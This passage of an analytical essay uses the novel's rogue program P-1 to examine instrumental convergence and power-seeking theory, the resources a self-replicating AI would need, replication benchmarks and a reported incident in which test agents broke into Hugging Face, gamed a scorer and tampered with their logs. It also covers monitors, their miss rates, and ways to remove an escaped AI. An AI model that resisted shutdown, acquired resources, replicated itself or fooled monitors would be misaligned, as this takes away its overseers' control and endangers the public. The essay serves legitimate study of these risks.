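P-1's comparison works better as an account of its behaviour. Evolution gave animals hunger directly, so a hungry animal eats without having to work out that food will help it raise young. Gregory gave his program its two aims in much the same way. Philosophers call a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake a final goal, and P-1's hunger and fear began as final goals. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, as money is for most people.

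About thirty years after the novel, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that advanced AI systems would seek resources and safety even if nobody had programmed them to, because both are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. If they were right, Gregory could have released a program with a different purpose and still ended up with something like P-1.

### Omohundro's chess robot

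Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present in a system unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He presented the argument in a ten-minute conference talk and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which he chose because it sounds harmless.

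He started by defining an intelligent system, whatever its design, as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software. A better search algorithm would help the robot in every future game, so it has a strong reason to look for one. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would also do damage in every future game, so the robot has reason to study itself closely and state its goal exactly before it changes anything.

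The next step relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. To avoid such losses, a system has to choose as if it gave every outcome a score and picked the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Economists call these scores a utility function. Competition removes only the flaws that rivals are already exploiting, but Omohundro thought that a system able to inspect its own design would look for the others too, and so become increasingly rational.

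Omohundro argues that the robot will also try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will resist having draughts added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would improve its game, and its goal of playing chess includes no rule against stealing. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would keep copies of itself in different places, because damage is usually local, and would break into computers and rob banks to get the computing power and money it needs. The owner of a captured mainframe would see little difference between this robot and P-1.

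### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom (2012) began *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, his claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. With only this thesis to go on, it would be very hard to predict what an intelligent machine would do.

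The convergence thesis makes some predictions possible again. According to Bostrom, achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent or better informed, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources.

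He argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on its own existence. If it is still around then, it will often be able to make success more likely. The argument for keeping its goals is similar, because a future self that wanted something else wouldn't work towards what the agent wants now.

Bostrom's argument assumes less than Omohundro's. The agent has to be good at finding means to its ends, but it doesn't have to make itself perfectly rational. Bostrom pointed out that an agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit the inconsistency.

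He also qualified most of the items. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. An agent with poor technology may find that extra resources are not worth the effort of acquiring them. A program that can copy itself may place little value on any particular copy, in which case preserving its goals matters more than preserving that copy.

In a footnote, Bostrom objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Filling in a tax return helps people with most of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. P-1 compares its aims to hunger and fear, the kind of urge that Bostrom wanted to keep out of the theory.

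In Scientific American, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It would have a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. Russell wrote that this drive to survive is neither innate nor introduced by humans. P-1's drive to acquire memory, however, came from Gregory, who told the program to take it, so the capture of the first 114 computers doesn't illustrate instrumental convergence.

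At that point the program couldn't have had instrumental goals in any case. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) limits its version of the thesis to agents that are strategic enough and plan in suitable ways. The early program learns by trial and error and doesn't work out in advance what its actions will lead to. By the time it contacts Gregory, P-1 does plan, and some of its plans have no obvious connection to his instructions.

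### Resources: Crysto and money

One way to test those later plans is to ask whether Omohundro's chess player would have made them too if Gregory had released it instead.

Crysto, the experimental memory, seems to appeal to P-1's original hunger for memory. That hunger would explain adding Crysto to the computers P-1 already uses, but not giving them up to move into it. The unit that Gregory and Dr. Hundley set out to build would hold 4 gigabytes, and P-1 already has 5.8, so P-1 would lose nearly a third of its memory by moving.

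Crysto offers speed, and memory all in one place. Sending P-1 a megabyte of data from another computer over a leased line at 9,600 bits a second takes nearly 15 minutes. A large System/360 could read as much from its own core in well under a second. According to Palo Alto Networks' reviewer, P-1 wants a dedicated system to expand into. This only makes sense for a program that uses its memory to do something. By now P-1 seems to treat memory as a means of thinking, and a chess player would want Crysto for the same reason.

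Money is the clearest instrumental goal in the book. Gregory never mentioned it, and P-1 can use it only to get people to do things. A chess-playing program that needed new hardware would also need money to pay engineers. Ryan comes closest to Omohundro here, since Omohundro's chess robot robs banks for much the same purpose.

P-1 clearly shows the drive for resources, although Gregory's instruction spoils most of the evidence. The instruction set no upper limit, but Bostrom argued that a limit might not help. An agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, as long as checking didn't set back any of its goals.

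### Survival: Pi-Delta

Neither of the aims Gregory gave P-1 was survival. A program that cared only about avoiding detection could do so by deleting itself. P-1's other aim, acquiring memory, gives it a reason to survive, because a deleted program holds no memory. Even with this unusual pair of final goals, P-1 would need to survive for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave, which is that survival helps an agent achieve its goals.

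P-1 is drawn to Pi-Delta partly because of its independent power supply. Power cuts are a danger to the program, though a smaller one than they seem, because the magnetised rings of core memory keep their contents without electricity. But after a power cut, operators would normally restart a computer by loading its supervisor from disk, which would remove P-1 from that machine unless it had also altered the copy on disk.

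While P-1 is spread across the continent, even a large blackout would do it little harm. One like the blackout of July 1977, which left most of New York without power for up to a day, might disable a few hundred of P-1's 20,000 computers. A private power supply matters far more to a program that keeps most of itself in a single memory unit, so wanting Crysto gives P-1 a reason to want somewhere like Pi-Delta.

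Moving into one building would still be an odd choice for one of Omohundro's systems. He expected them to protect themselves by scattering copies of themselves, as P-1 had done for years before the move.

P-1 shows the drive to survive, but in the end it seems to want survival for more than its usefulness. It tells Gregory "I don't want to die," which would be a strange thing to say if it meant only that a dead program can't store anything. Bostrom thought that most humans value their own survival as a final goal but that artificial agents wouldn't have to, so P-1 is more human in this respect than his theory requires.

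### Self-improvement: P-1's code

P-1 rewrites its own code and fixes the parts that Gregory wrote badly. It does this partly because Gregory gave it tools for analysing and generating routines, and partly because it wants more memory. Shortening the program by 4K on each of its 20,195 computers would free about 79 megabytes, as much as P-1 could get by capturing some 275 more computers of average size, without risking a break-in. Omohundro made the same point more generally: a system spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits from it for the rest of its life.

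P-1's reading is harder to explain as an instrumental drive. Daily newspapers might warn it that someone had noticed strange telephone bills, and novels might help it predict people once it depends on them. But P-1 reads the complete works of Faulkner, which seems more than it needs for that purpose, and Bostrom saw no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge that is useless for its goals. P-1 may have come to enjoy reading, which would be a final goal that nobody gave it.

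### Keeping its goals

Goal preservation is the one instrumental drive that P-1 mostly lacks. Gregory had told it not to interrupt anyone's work, but P-1 stops a company's mainframe to talk to him. It was also supposed to delete itself if its host computer needed it to, but it fights soldiers to stay alive. It then stops fighting in order to save lives, which has nothing to do with either of Gregory's aims.

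Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions in which a system would deliberately change its own goals. It might delete part of its utility function to save space, or make itself want revenge to deter attacks. Neither fits P-1 well. Dropping its rule about deletion would have freed only a few bytes, too few to justify the change.

A simpler explanation is that P-1 lost the rule without deciding to. Copies that obeyed the rule would sometimes delete themselves, so copies in which it was damaged would eventually outnumber them. If one copy in a thousand had lost the rule, and half of the obedient copies deleted themselves each month, the copies without it would be in the majority after ten months. In this way, a program can come to behave as if it wanted to survive, even if nobody programmed that wish and the program never worked out that survival is useful.

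P-1 also does not cheat by falsifying its record of success. Omohundro warned that a chess robot whose goal was to increase its recorded number of wins might simply change the record and stop playing. P-1 could have written a billion K of memory in its status report and done nothing more. Instead it keeps capturing real computers, which suggests that its goal refers to actual memory rather than the reported figure, as Omohundro thought a goal should.

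It is unclear whether P-1's aims change. A determined reader could take the book as an illustration of the theory of instrumental drives, in which P-1 wants memory and secrecy to the end and everything else, including its attachment to Gregory, is a means to them. The explosion after Gregory's death is hard to explain on that reading.

### Caution without fear

A program whose only goal was more memory would be quite cautious, even without Gregory's order to avoid detection. Suppose it holds 100 computers and can try to capture 10 more, but there is a probability p that the attempt will expose it and it will lose them all. If it tries, the expected number of computers is 110 × (1 − p), which is more than 100 only if p is below 10/110, or about 9%. The program should therefore try if the risk is 5%, which gives an expected 104.5 computers, but not if the risk is 12%, which gives 96.8.

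As P-1 acquires more computers, it should accept less risk for the same gain. With 20,000 computers, an attempt to capture 10 more is worth making only if the risk of losing everything is below 10/20,010, or one in 2,001. This may partly explain why P-1 grows so much more slowly after its first day.

The same reasoning explains why P-1 leaves a computer when someone there might suspect it. It loses one computer if it leaves, but all N if it stays and the suspicion leads to the discovery of the whole program. It should therefore leave whenever the chance of that discovery is greater than 1/N, which is about one in 20,000 for 20,195 computers. An onlooker would probably call this nervous, though the program is only comparing expected losses.

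Adding fear as a separate aim makes the program even more cautious. Suppose the program with 100 computers also counts being caught as losing another 100. The value of trying is now 110 × (1 − p) − 100p, and the highest risk of being caught that it will accept falls from 9% to 10/210, or just under 5%.

Judging risks by the expected number of computers is still a poor substitute for fear, because it allows the program to keep taking a bad risk long after a frightened animal would have stopped. Suppose the program starts with 100 computers, and each attempt to gain more carries a 5% risk of losing everything and otherwise increases its holdings by 10%. Every attempt raises the expected number, so every attempt seems worth making. After 50 attempts the expected number is about 900, but there is a 92% chance that the program has none. The average is high only because the program has more than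 11,000 computers in the few cases where it survives.

### What Turner and his colleagues proved

The chess robot is only one example, and an argument about "almost any goal" needs a way to count goals. Alexander Turner and four colleagues gave one in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, revised for a conference in 2021).

Turner and his colleagues used a kind of map from reinforcement learning that shows every state the agent could be in and where each available action leads. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a score. The optimal policy is the way of acting that collects the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. When they wrote that optimal policies "tend to" take an action, they meant that the action is best for most reward functions. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

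An agent doesn't have to feel fear, or be a computer, for staying on to suit most of the goals it might have. Suppose a program can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. Nobody knows which of the four it prefers. If every ranking of them is equally likely, each state has the same chance of being ranked first, so staying on is best for three-quarters of the possible goals. With 99 states to choose from after staying on, it would be best for 99% of possible goals.

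The proof swaps scores between states. When a goal gives shutdown the highest score, swapping that score with the score of a state the program could reach by staying on produces a goal that favours staying on. In the example, each goal that favours shutdown produces three that favour staying on. The theorems extend this to much more complicated maps with the right symmetry, which roughly means that the options one action leaves open must include a matching copy of the options the other leaves open.

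The agent in these theorems knows its whole environment and never makes a mistake, whereas P-1 has to discover its network one telephone line at a time. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results in 2022 to some agents that don't choose perfectly. The larger assumption is that we can learn something about actual goals by counting possible ones. Programmers don't choose goals at random, and neither did Gregory. Turner and his colleagues made no claim about when large AI systems might plausibly seek power.

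### Objections

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's list, also by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. He found no similar lean towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources. If Gallow is right, P-1 does nearly the opposite of what such an agent would tend to do, because it gathers resources eagerly and lets its goals change.

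Gallow also complained that some definitions of power make the thesis trivially true. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, everyone has a reason to want it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to answer this with a definition that doesn't mention what the agent wants. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or give them a wider range of probabilities.

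Tarsney then proved two main results about an agent with random final goals. If one position offers everything another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position extends the range in every direction, as a general resource like money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. He thought survival would usually count as this kind of improvement, because a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and has other options too.

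Tarsney accepted that these results are mathematically simple and that real choices rarely fit them, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. He also showed that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two should choose the first position, where it is certain to get a good outcome instead of having an 80% chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 60% instead of 50%.

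P-1 faces a choice between its scattered network and Pi-Delta. The network protects it better against being wiped out, while Pi-Delta, a large, fast memory in one guarded building, is better for any task that needs all of P-1 at once. We can't predict which it will choose just from knowing that it wants power, since a chess-playing machine might well choose differently from a program that wanted only to be left alone.

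Tarsney thought the thesis would predict more about an agent with a good chance of absolute power, since being able to bring about anything suits every goal. It predicts much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may want. P-1 lives in such a world, since an army with explosives can defeat it even if it has taken over most of the mainframes in America.

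*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a different step. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. For example, a person who could get rich by robbing a friend usually doesn't, even though the money would be useful. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one would have to show that they care so little about the consequences that they would accept them to reach their other goals.

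Omohundro's definition allows for this, since he described drives as tendencies that other goals can counteract, and he recommended building in goals that would. The disagreement is over how strong those goals would have to be and how reliably programmers could build them in. Gregory's rule about not disturbing the host computers was a modest attempt at such a goal, and P-1 outgrew it. But Gregory was an amateur and the plot needed something to go wrong, so his failure is weak evidence about what other programmers could do.

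*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, objected that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space its programmers gave it. An ordinary chess program considers only chess moves, and stopping someone from unplugging it isn't a chess move. The objection holds for ordinary chess programs but not for P-1, whose moves from the beginning consist of breaking into computers and using telephone lines.

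In the post *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI system of a general kind could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They thought the weak claim was almost certainly true. The strong claim needs further assumptions, for instance that if a system could lose out through inconsistent choices, it often would. But people are inconsistent and mostly avoid losing their money over and over. A system might also judge it dangerous to become perfectly rational, because it could lose values it had failed to write down.

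They offered humans as possible counterexamples, since many people avoid self-improvement or reject powerful careers. A reader replied under the post that giving up something useful for something one enjoys proves nothing, because useful things are meant to be used that way. People who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti still had a reason to earn the money. The reply is fair, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because almost any failure to seek power could count as giving it up for something more enjoyable.

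Omohundro had little patience with his critics. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument about the chess robot and explain it to his friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. But his one-sentence argument concludes only that the robot "should" try to stay switched on, which the nephew could understand without knowing whether a real robot would.

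### Whether a novel can be evidence

P-1 seeks power supplies and money because Ryan wrote it that way, so its behaviour can't show that real programs would seek them. Ryan could just as easily have imagined a program that took some spare memory and then sat idle for three years, but a novel about it would have been much harder to sell.

Hunger and fear are the motives a human author would think of first, and Bostrom warned against assuming that machines would have human motives. He used an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who noted that old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would share the artist's attraction to women.

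A story can give a little more support to the weak claim that Armstrong and his colleagues described. A plot in which each step follows from the one before is a fair answer to someone who doubts that a program could ever come to want a power supply. Ryan's steps from memory to money and from Crysto to Pi-Delta mostly do follow. This shows that a man who knew computers could work out such consequences in 1977, long before Omohundro wrote about them, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are.

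Even as a thought experiment, the novel doesn't test the convergence thesis very well, because Gregory programs in the two aims that the thesis is supposed to explain. James Hogan did much the same in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, where the scientists deliberately give Spartacus a survival instinct. A better test would have been a story in which Gregory writes a payroll program with neither aim and finds, three years later, that it has been stealing from banks to buy a faster computer.

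## What an escaped program needs to keep running

P-1 needs computers, electricity, lines between the computers and engineers to repair them. For most of the novel, the owners of 20,000 mainframes pay for nearly all of this because they need working mainframes themselves. P-1 needs money only for telephone calls and, later, for the Crysto memory. The owners never agreed to run P-1, so it also depends on nobody finding and deleting it.

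An escaped program needs its computers repaired. Real mainframes broke down, and their makers sent engineers to maintain them. If each of P-1's computers needed only one visit a month, that would be more than 650 visits a day, none of which P-1 has to arrange. P-1 is worse off at Pi-Delta, because the building can supply its own power for a long time but has no way to repair its computers, and the people who could repair them now know what is running there.

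A present-day AI system that copied itself to new computers and kept itself running would have much the same needs. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication. METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI systems, was among the first to study those needs. By May 2024 it had a list of about a dozen tasks that would indicate the ability, according to a post from that month, *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*. OpenAI's GPT-4, with some simple supporting software, could do a few of them, though not reliably.

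In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of how AI agents outside anyone's control might multiply. The agents would have to get hold of a model, earn money, acquire processors and avoid being shut down. METR suggested that they could earn money through email fraud against businesses and hide their processors in many small groups. Based on estimates rather than an experiment, it found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents.

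Money matters much more to METR's agents than to P-1. *We might be dropping the ball* gives the example of a processor that costs a dollar an hour to rent, so a copy running on one would have to earn $8,760 a year. If it earned less, it would stop when its money ran out. In return, the company renting out the processor would power and repair it, as the mainframe owners did for P-1, and would have little reason to look for an intruder while the customer kept paying. But payments leave a trail, which P-1 could avoid because it mostly takes what it needs.

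### Moving P-1 over telephone lines and microwave links

In the later of the novel's two status reports, P-1 holds about 290 kilobytes on a typical computer, an eighth of the average in the earlier report. An extra digit in the earlier total would explain the difference. Without it, the total would be 26,609K on 114 machines, or 233K each. The mistake could be Ryan's or a copying error in the review that quotes the report.

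At 4,800 bits a second, a good speed for a business telephone line, one computer's 290-kilobyte share of P-1 takes about eight minutes to send. Sending all of P-1 over a single link of 50,000 bits a second, the usual speed on the ARPANET, takes nearly 11 days. But if each of the 20,000 computers had its own line and somewhere to send its share, they could all send at once and move the whole of P-1 in the same eight minutes. P-1 loses this advantage when it gathers itself in one building.

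P-1 tries to escape from Pi-Delta over microwave links, which were much faster than telephone lines. Chains of microwave towers carried much of North America's long-distance telephone traffic, with more than a thousand calls on one radio channel. AT&T's digital data service, which opened in 1974, sent 1.544 million bits a second over such a channel, using frequencies below those of the calls. Purely digital microwave radios, introduced later in the decade, carried about 90 million bits a second.

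| What P-1 sends | Telephone line (4,800 bits a second) | ARPANET link (50,000) | Data stream under telephone calls (1.544 million) | Digital microwave (90 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer's share, 290 kilobytes | 8 minutes | 46 seconds | 1.5 seconds | under 0.1 second |
| History file, 115 megabytes | 2.2 days | 5.1 hours | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| All of P-1, 5.8 gigabytes | 112 days | 10.7 days | 8.3 hours | 8.6 minutes |

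Summaries of the novel don't specify which kind of link Pi-Delta had. With the slower one, the soldiers would have had most of a working day to find and destroy the antennas, so it is believable that the escape failed. With the faster one, they would have had to act very quickly. Over either link, P-1 could have sent a small working copy in a second or two. Such a copy might be what answers Linda at Waterloo, although without the history file it might know very little about her.

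### Why a language model can't spread itself so thinly

A large language model is far bigger to move than P-1. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, which anyone can download. At four bits each, they fill 500 gigabytes, about 86 times the size of P-1. A server with eight H100 processors, which data centres use for AI, has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model with a little left over for running it. The server costs several hundred thousand dollars and can draw about 10 kilowatts.

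P-1 could run in 290 kilobytes on each computer because Gregory's program set up a working copy on every machine it took over. A small piece of a language model can't work on its own, because choosing each token requires a calculation that passes through all the model's layers in order. Splitting Kimi K2.5 into 290-kilobyte pieces, with one on each computer, would require 1.7 million computers, and losing any of them could interrupt the work unless another computer held a copy of the missing piece.

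The lines would also be too slow. Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers, and each passes 7,168 numbers to the next. At two bytes a number, sending them over a 4,800-bit-per-second line takes about 24 seconds. Even if one 1970s computer could hold a whole layer and calculate instantly, each token would take 24 minutes, and a twenty-word reply to Gregory would take more than ten hours.

Modern connections make it possible to divide a model among fewer, more powerful computers. In 2022 a project called Petals ran a model of 176 billion parameters on graphics processors connected over the internet, at about one token a second, which is slow but usable. An escaped program could also use a smaller model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one A100, an older data-centre processor.

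Copying 54 gigabytes over a connection of a billion bits a second takes about seven minutes, slightly less time than P-1 needs to send one machine's share over a telephone line. Connection speed is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in 1977. Suitable processors are the scarce resource, and the owner of an expensive one is more likely to notice something else using it.

### Tests of self-replication

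In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. It divides replication into four groups of tasks: obtaining the model's weights (its parameters), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computer, and staying there. In one task the model has to pass financial companies' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. No group covers electricity, network links or repairs, presumably because whoever runs the computer provides them.

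The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. P-1 is nearly the opposite, since it copies itself and stays hidden for years before it does much with money.

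A score of 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance of escaping, because a real escape would need success at every stage without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all of them only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than a real escape, and the UK AI Security Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate or that it would try to without being asked. At the time, the Institute knew of no model that had tried.

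In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies the hacking abilities of AI, reported an experiment that combined the stages. In a test environment, an agent (a model that can take actions as well as answer questions) broke into another computer, installed a model there and started it as a new agent, which could then attack the next computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives success rates of 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, 6 to 19% for a larger Qwen model and 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

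Opus succeeded 81% of the time at installing a copy of Qwen. It had no copy of itself to send, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. If Opus installs Qwen3.6-27B, the next break-in depends on Qwen, which succeeds about 33% of the time, so the chance of getting two computers in a row is 0.81 × 0.33, or about 27%. A chain of Qwen copies would grow only if each copy had more than three computers to try on average. P-1 doesn't have this problem, because each new copy receives everything the program has learned.

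The computers in the experiment also had known kinds of weakness for the agents to find. The copies inherited the original agent's prompt, the written instructions it works from, so the experiment measured the models' ability to spread, not their inclination to do so. Several experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worried more about criminals using agents like these than about agents getting out of control. Gregory's program also starts as one person's tool for breaking into computers.

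### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The closest case to P-1 so far outside controlled experiments came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

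The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Some agents had been given flaws that nobody could use to break in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on July 8 some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

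Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring would also include a check of their records to see how they had found the flags. Hundreds of agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

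Some agents thought that the records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, might show how the scorer worked. On July 11 they found a way in, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did this mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal the answers. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but gave reasons for joining anyway, such as helping the other agents on the board.

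Like P-1, the agents pooled what they learned. The message board served the same purpose as P-1's history file, since it kept results after the agent that found them stopped running. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and another recruited volunteers, which resembles the hierarchy P-1 would need to manage 20,000 copies. Some agents joined experiments whose results might help the others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own runs.

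The agents also tampered with their records. They developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the records contained at least a small test of it. When the agents explained their tampering, they always said it was to fool the automatic scorer and never mentioned hiding from people. P-1, by contrast, falsifies usage reports so that operators won't find it.

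That difference in purpose is the main reason not to treat the incident as a real-life P-1. P-1 wants memory and safety for as long as it exists, while the agents were trying to pass a test and used access to other people's computers to do so. The agents were also separate runs rather than one mind, with names for themselves and plans that sometimes conflicted. Most used an internal model that OpenAI had not released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, a summary of the report.

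The agents didn't copy themselves either. OpenAI started them, and they ran on its computers. Early on July 12 a large share of them stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the researchers had identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The researchers don't know why the runs ended. On July 13 Hugging Face cut off the remaining access. A program that depends on somebody else's experiment can stop running when the experiment ends, whereas P-1 had to survive Gregory's killer program.

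The attack lasted days, but it was part of a longer episode. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13. The outside researchers were not asked to examine either. They used AI models to read most of the records, which were too long to read by hand, and warned that the models were often unreliable. Their account of the motive is still fairly well supported, because the agents' messages match their private reasoning and much of the activity makes little sense without the scorer.

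### Finding and removing an escaped AI

One reason to doubt that an escaped AI would last is how much it would have to do. A reply under *We might be dropping the ball* argues that it would have to live at the edges of society and constantly fight off attempts to find it. To remain a serious threat, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. Spending a lot of money would attract the police. The commenter accepted that a superintelligent system could manage all this, but thought that models closer to human ability would do more damage inside the institutions that had chosen to use them.

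Growth would make the program easier to detect, because someone could notice each new computer, payment or accomplice. P-1 reduces this risk by using machines whose owners pay the bills, but even a tiny chance of detection at each of 20,000 sites adds up. A modern AI that needed large processors would have fewer machines to hide on and would use more of each machine's capacity.

The post itself takes the opposite view. Someone could download an open-weight model and start it again after the authorities had shut down every running copy. An agent might also leave a dormant copy on an ordinary computer. Shutting down the internet to stop the program would interrupt food supplies, and the program could spread again if it survived in just one place. The post concedes that early versions might be too stupid to survive a determined response. It gives a 60% chance that an AI able to adapt fully and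 resist shutdown would lead to a gradual loss of human control, but gives no basis for that number.

Others in the discussion argued more modestly that governments could limit such a program's size but would struggle to remove it completely. It could split into dozens or hundreds of independent groups, so finding one would not expose the rest. One commenter said they had rented three servers the week before, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. Those servers could have run three copies of Kimi K2.5.

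The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in 2008. Defenders soon took over the internet addresses it was supposed to get instructions from, and its creators abandoned it. In 2015 Hadi Asghari and two colleagues found that nearly a million machines still carried it. Conficker could last on neglected computers because it needed almost nothing from them. A language model needs a great deal from a computer to run, but while dormant it needs only enough storage for a large file.

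The two sides disagree less about removal than they seem to. A few surviving copies are enough to make the program permanent, and removing 99.9% of 20,000 copies would still leave 20. The doubters' stronger argument is that 20 hidden copies might never do much harm. That depends on how capable the model is and how quickly it can spread again, which nobody has yet had a chance to observe.

A program would be easier to stop before it escaped. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI now has another AI read its agents' reasoning and alert staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

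Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. If it had an independent one in five chance of catching an attack on each try, it would miss that attack all ten times only about 11% of the time. Its chance of catching many of the attacks it always missed was therefore probably close to zero, and running the same monitor more often would not help much. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so they may be harder to catch than most real ones.

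An AI that knew about the monitoring might also behave well until it could leave, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI could already be running elsewhere by the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, perhaps as smaller copies on stolen computers. The argument assumes an AI much more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents filled a message board with evidence of what they were doing.

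Another proposal is to control the processors. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence, which the authorities could withdraw to stop an escaped program. This wouldn't have stopped P-1, which runs on any System/360, but it suits a program that needs a few expensive chips. It would work only if the countries with access to such chips cooperated and the AI couldn't bypass the licence check. Chips without the check would also stay in use for years.

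Once an AI had spread around the world, the remaining options for stopping it would be much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three for RAND, an American research institute: shutting down the global internet, damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the first one. All three would have serious drawbacks and might not work. The last is like Gregory's killer program on a much larger scale, and whoever released it would find it just as hard to tell whether it had worked.

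Before choosing any of them, a government would have to know what it was fighting. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape how they dealt with other countries. In the novel, Burke has the same problem when he investigates the intrusion at Pi-Delta, and he solves it by tracing the program to the man who wrote it. Investigators might not be able to trace an AI to a particular person if it was made from a model that anyone can download.
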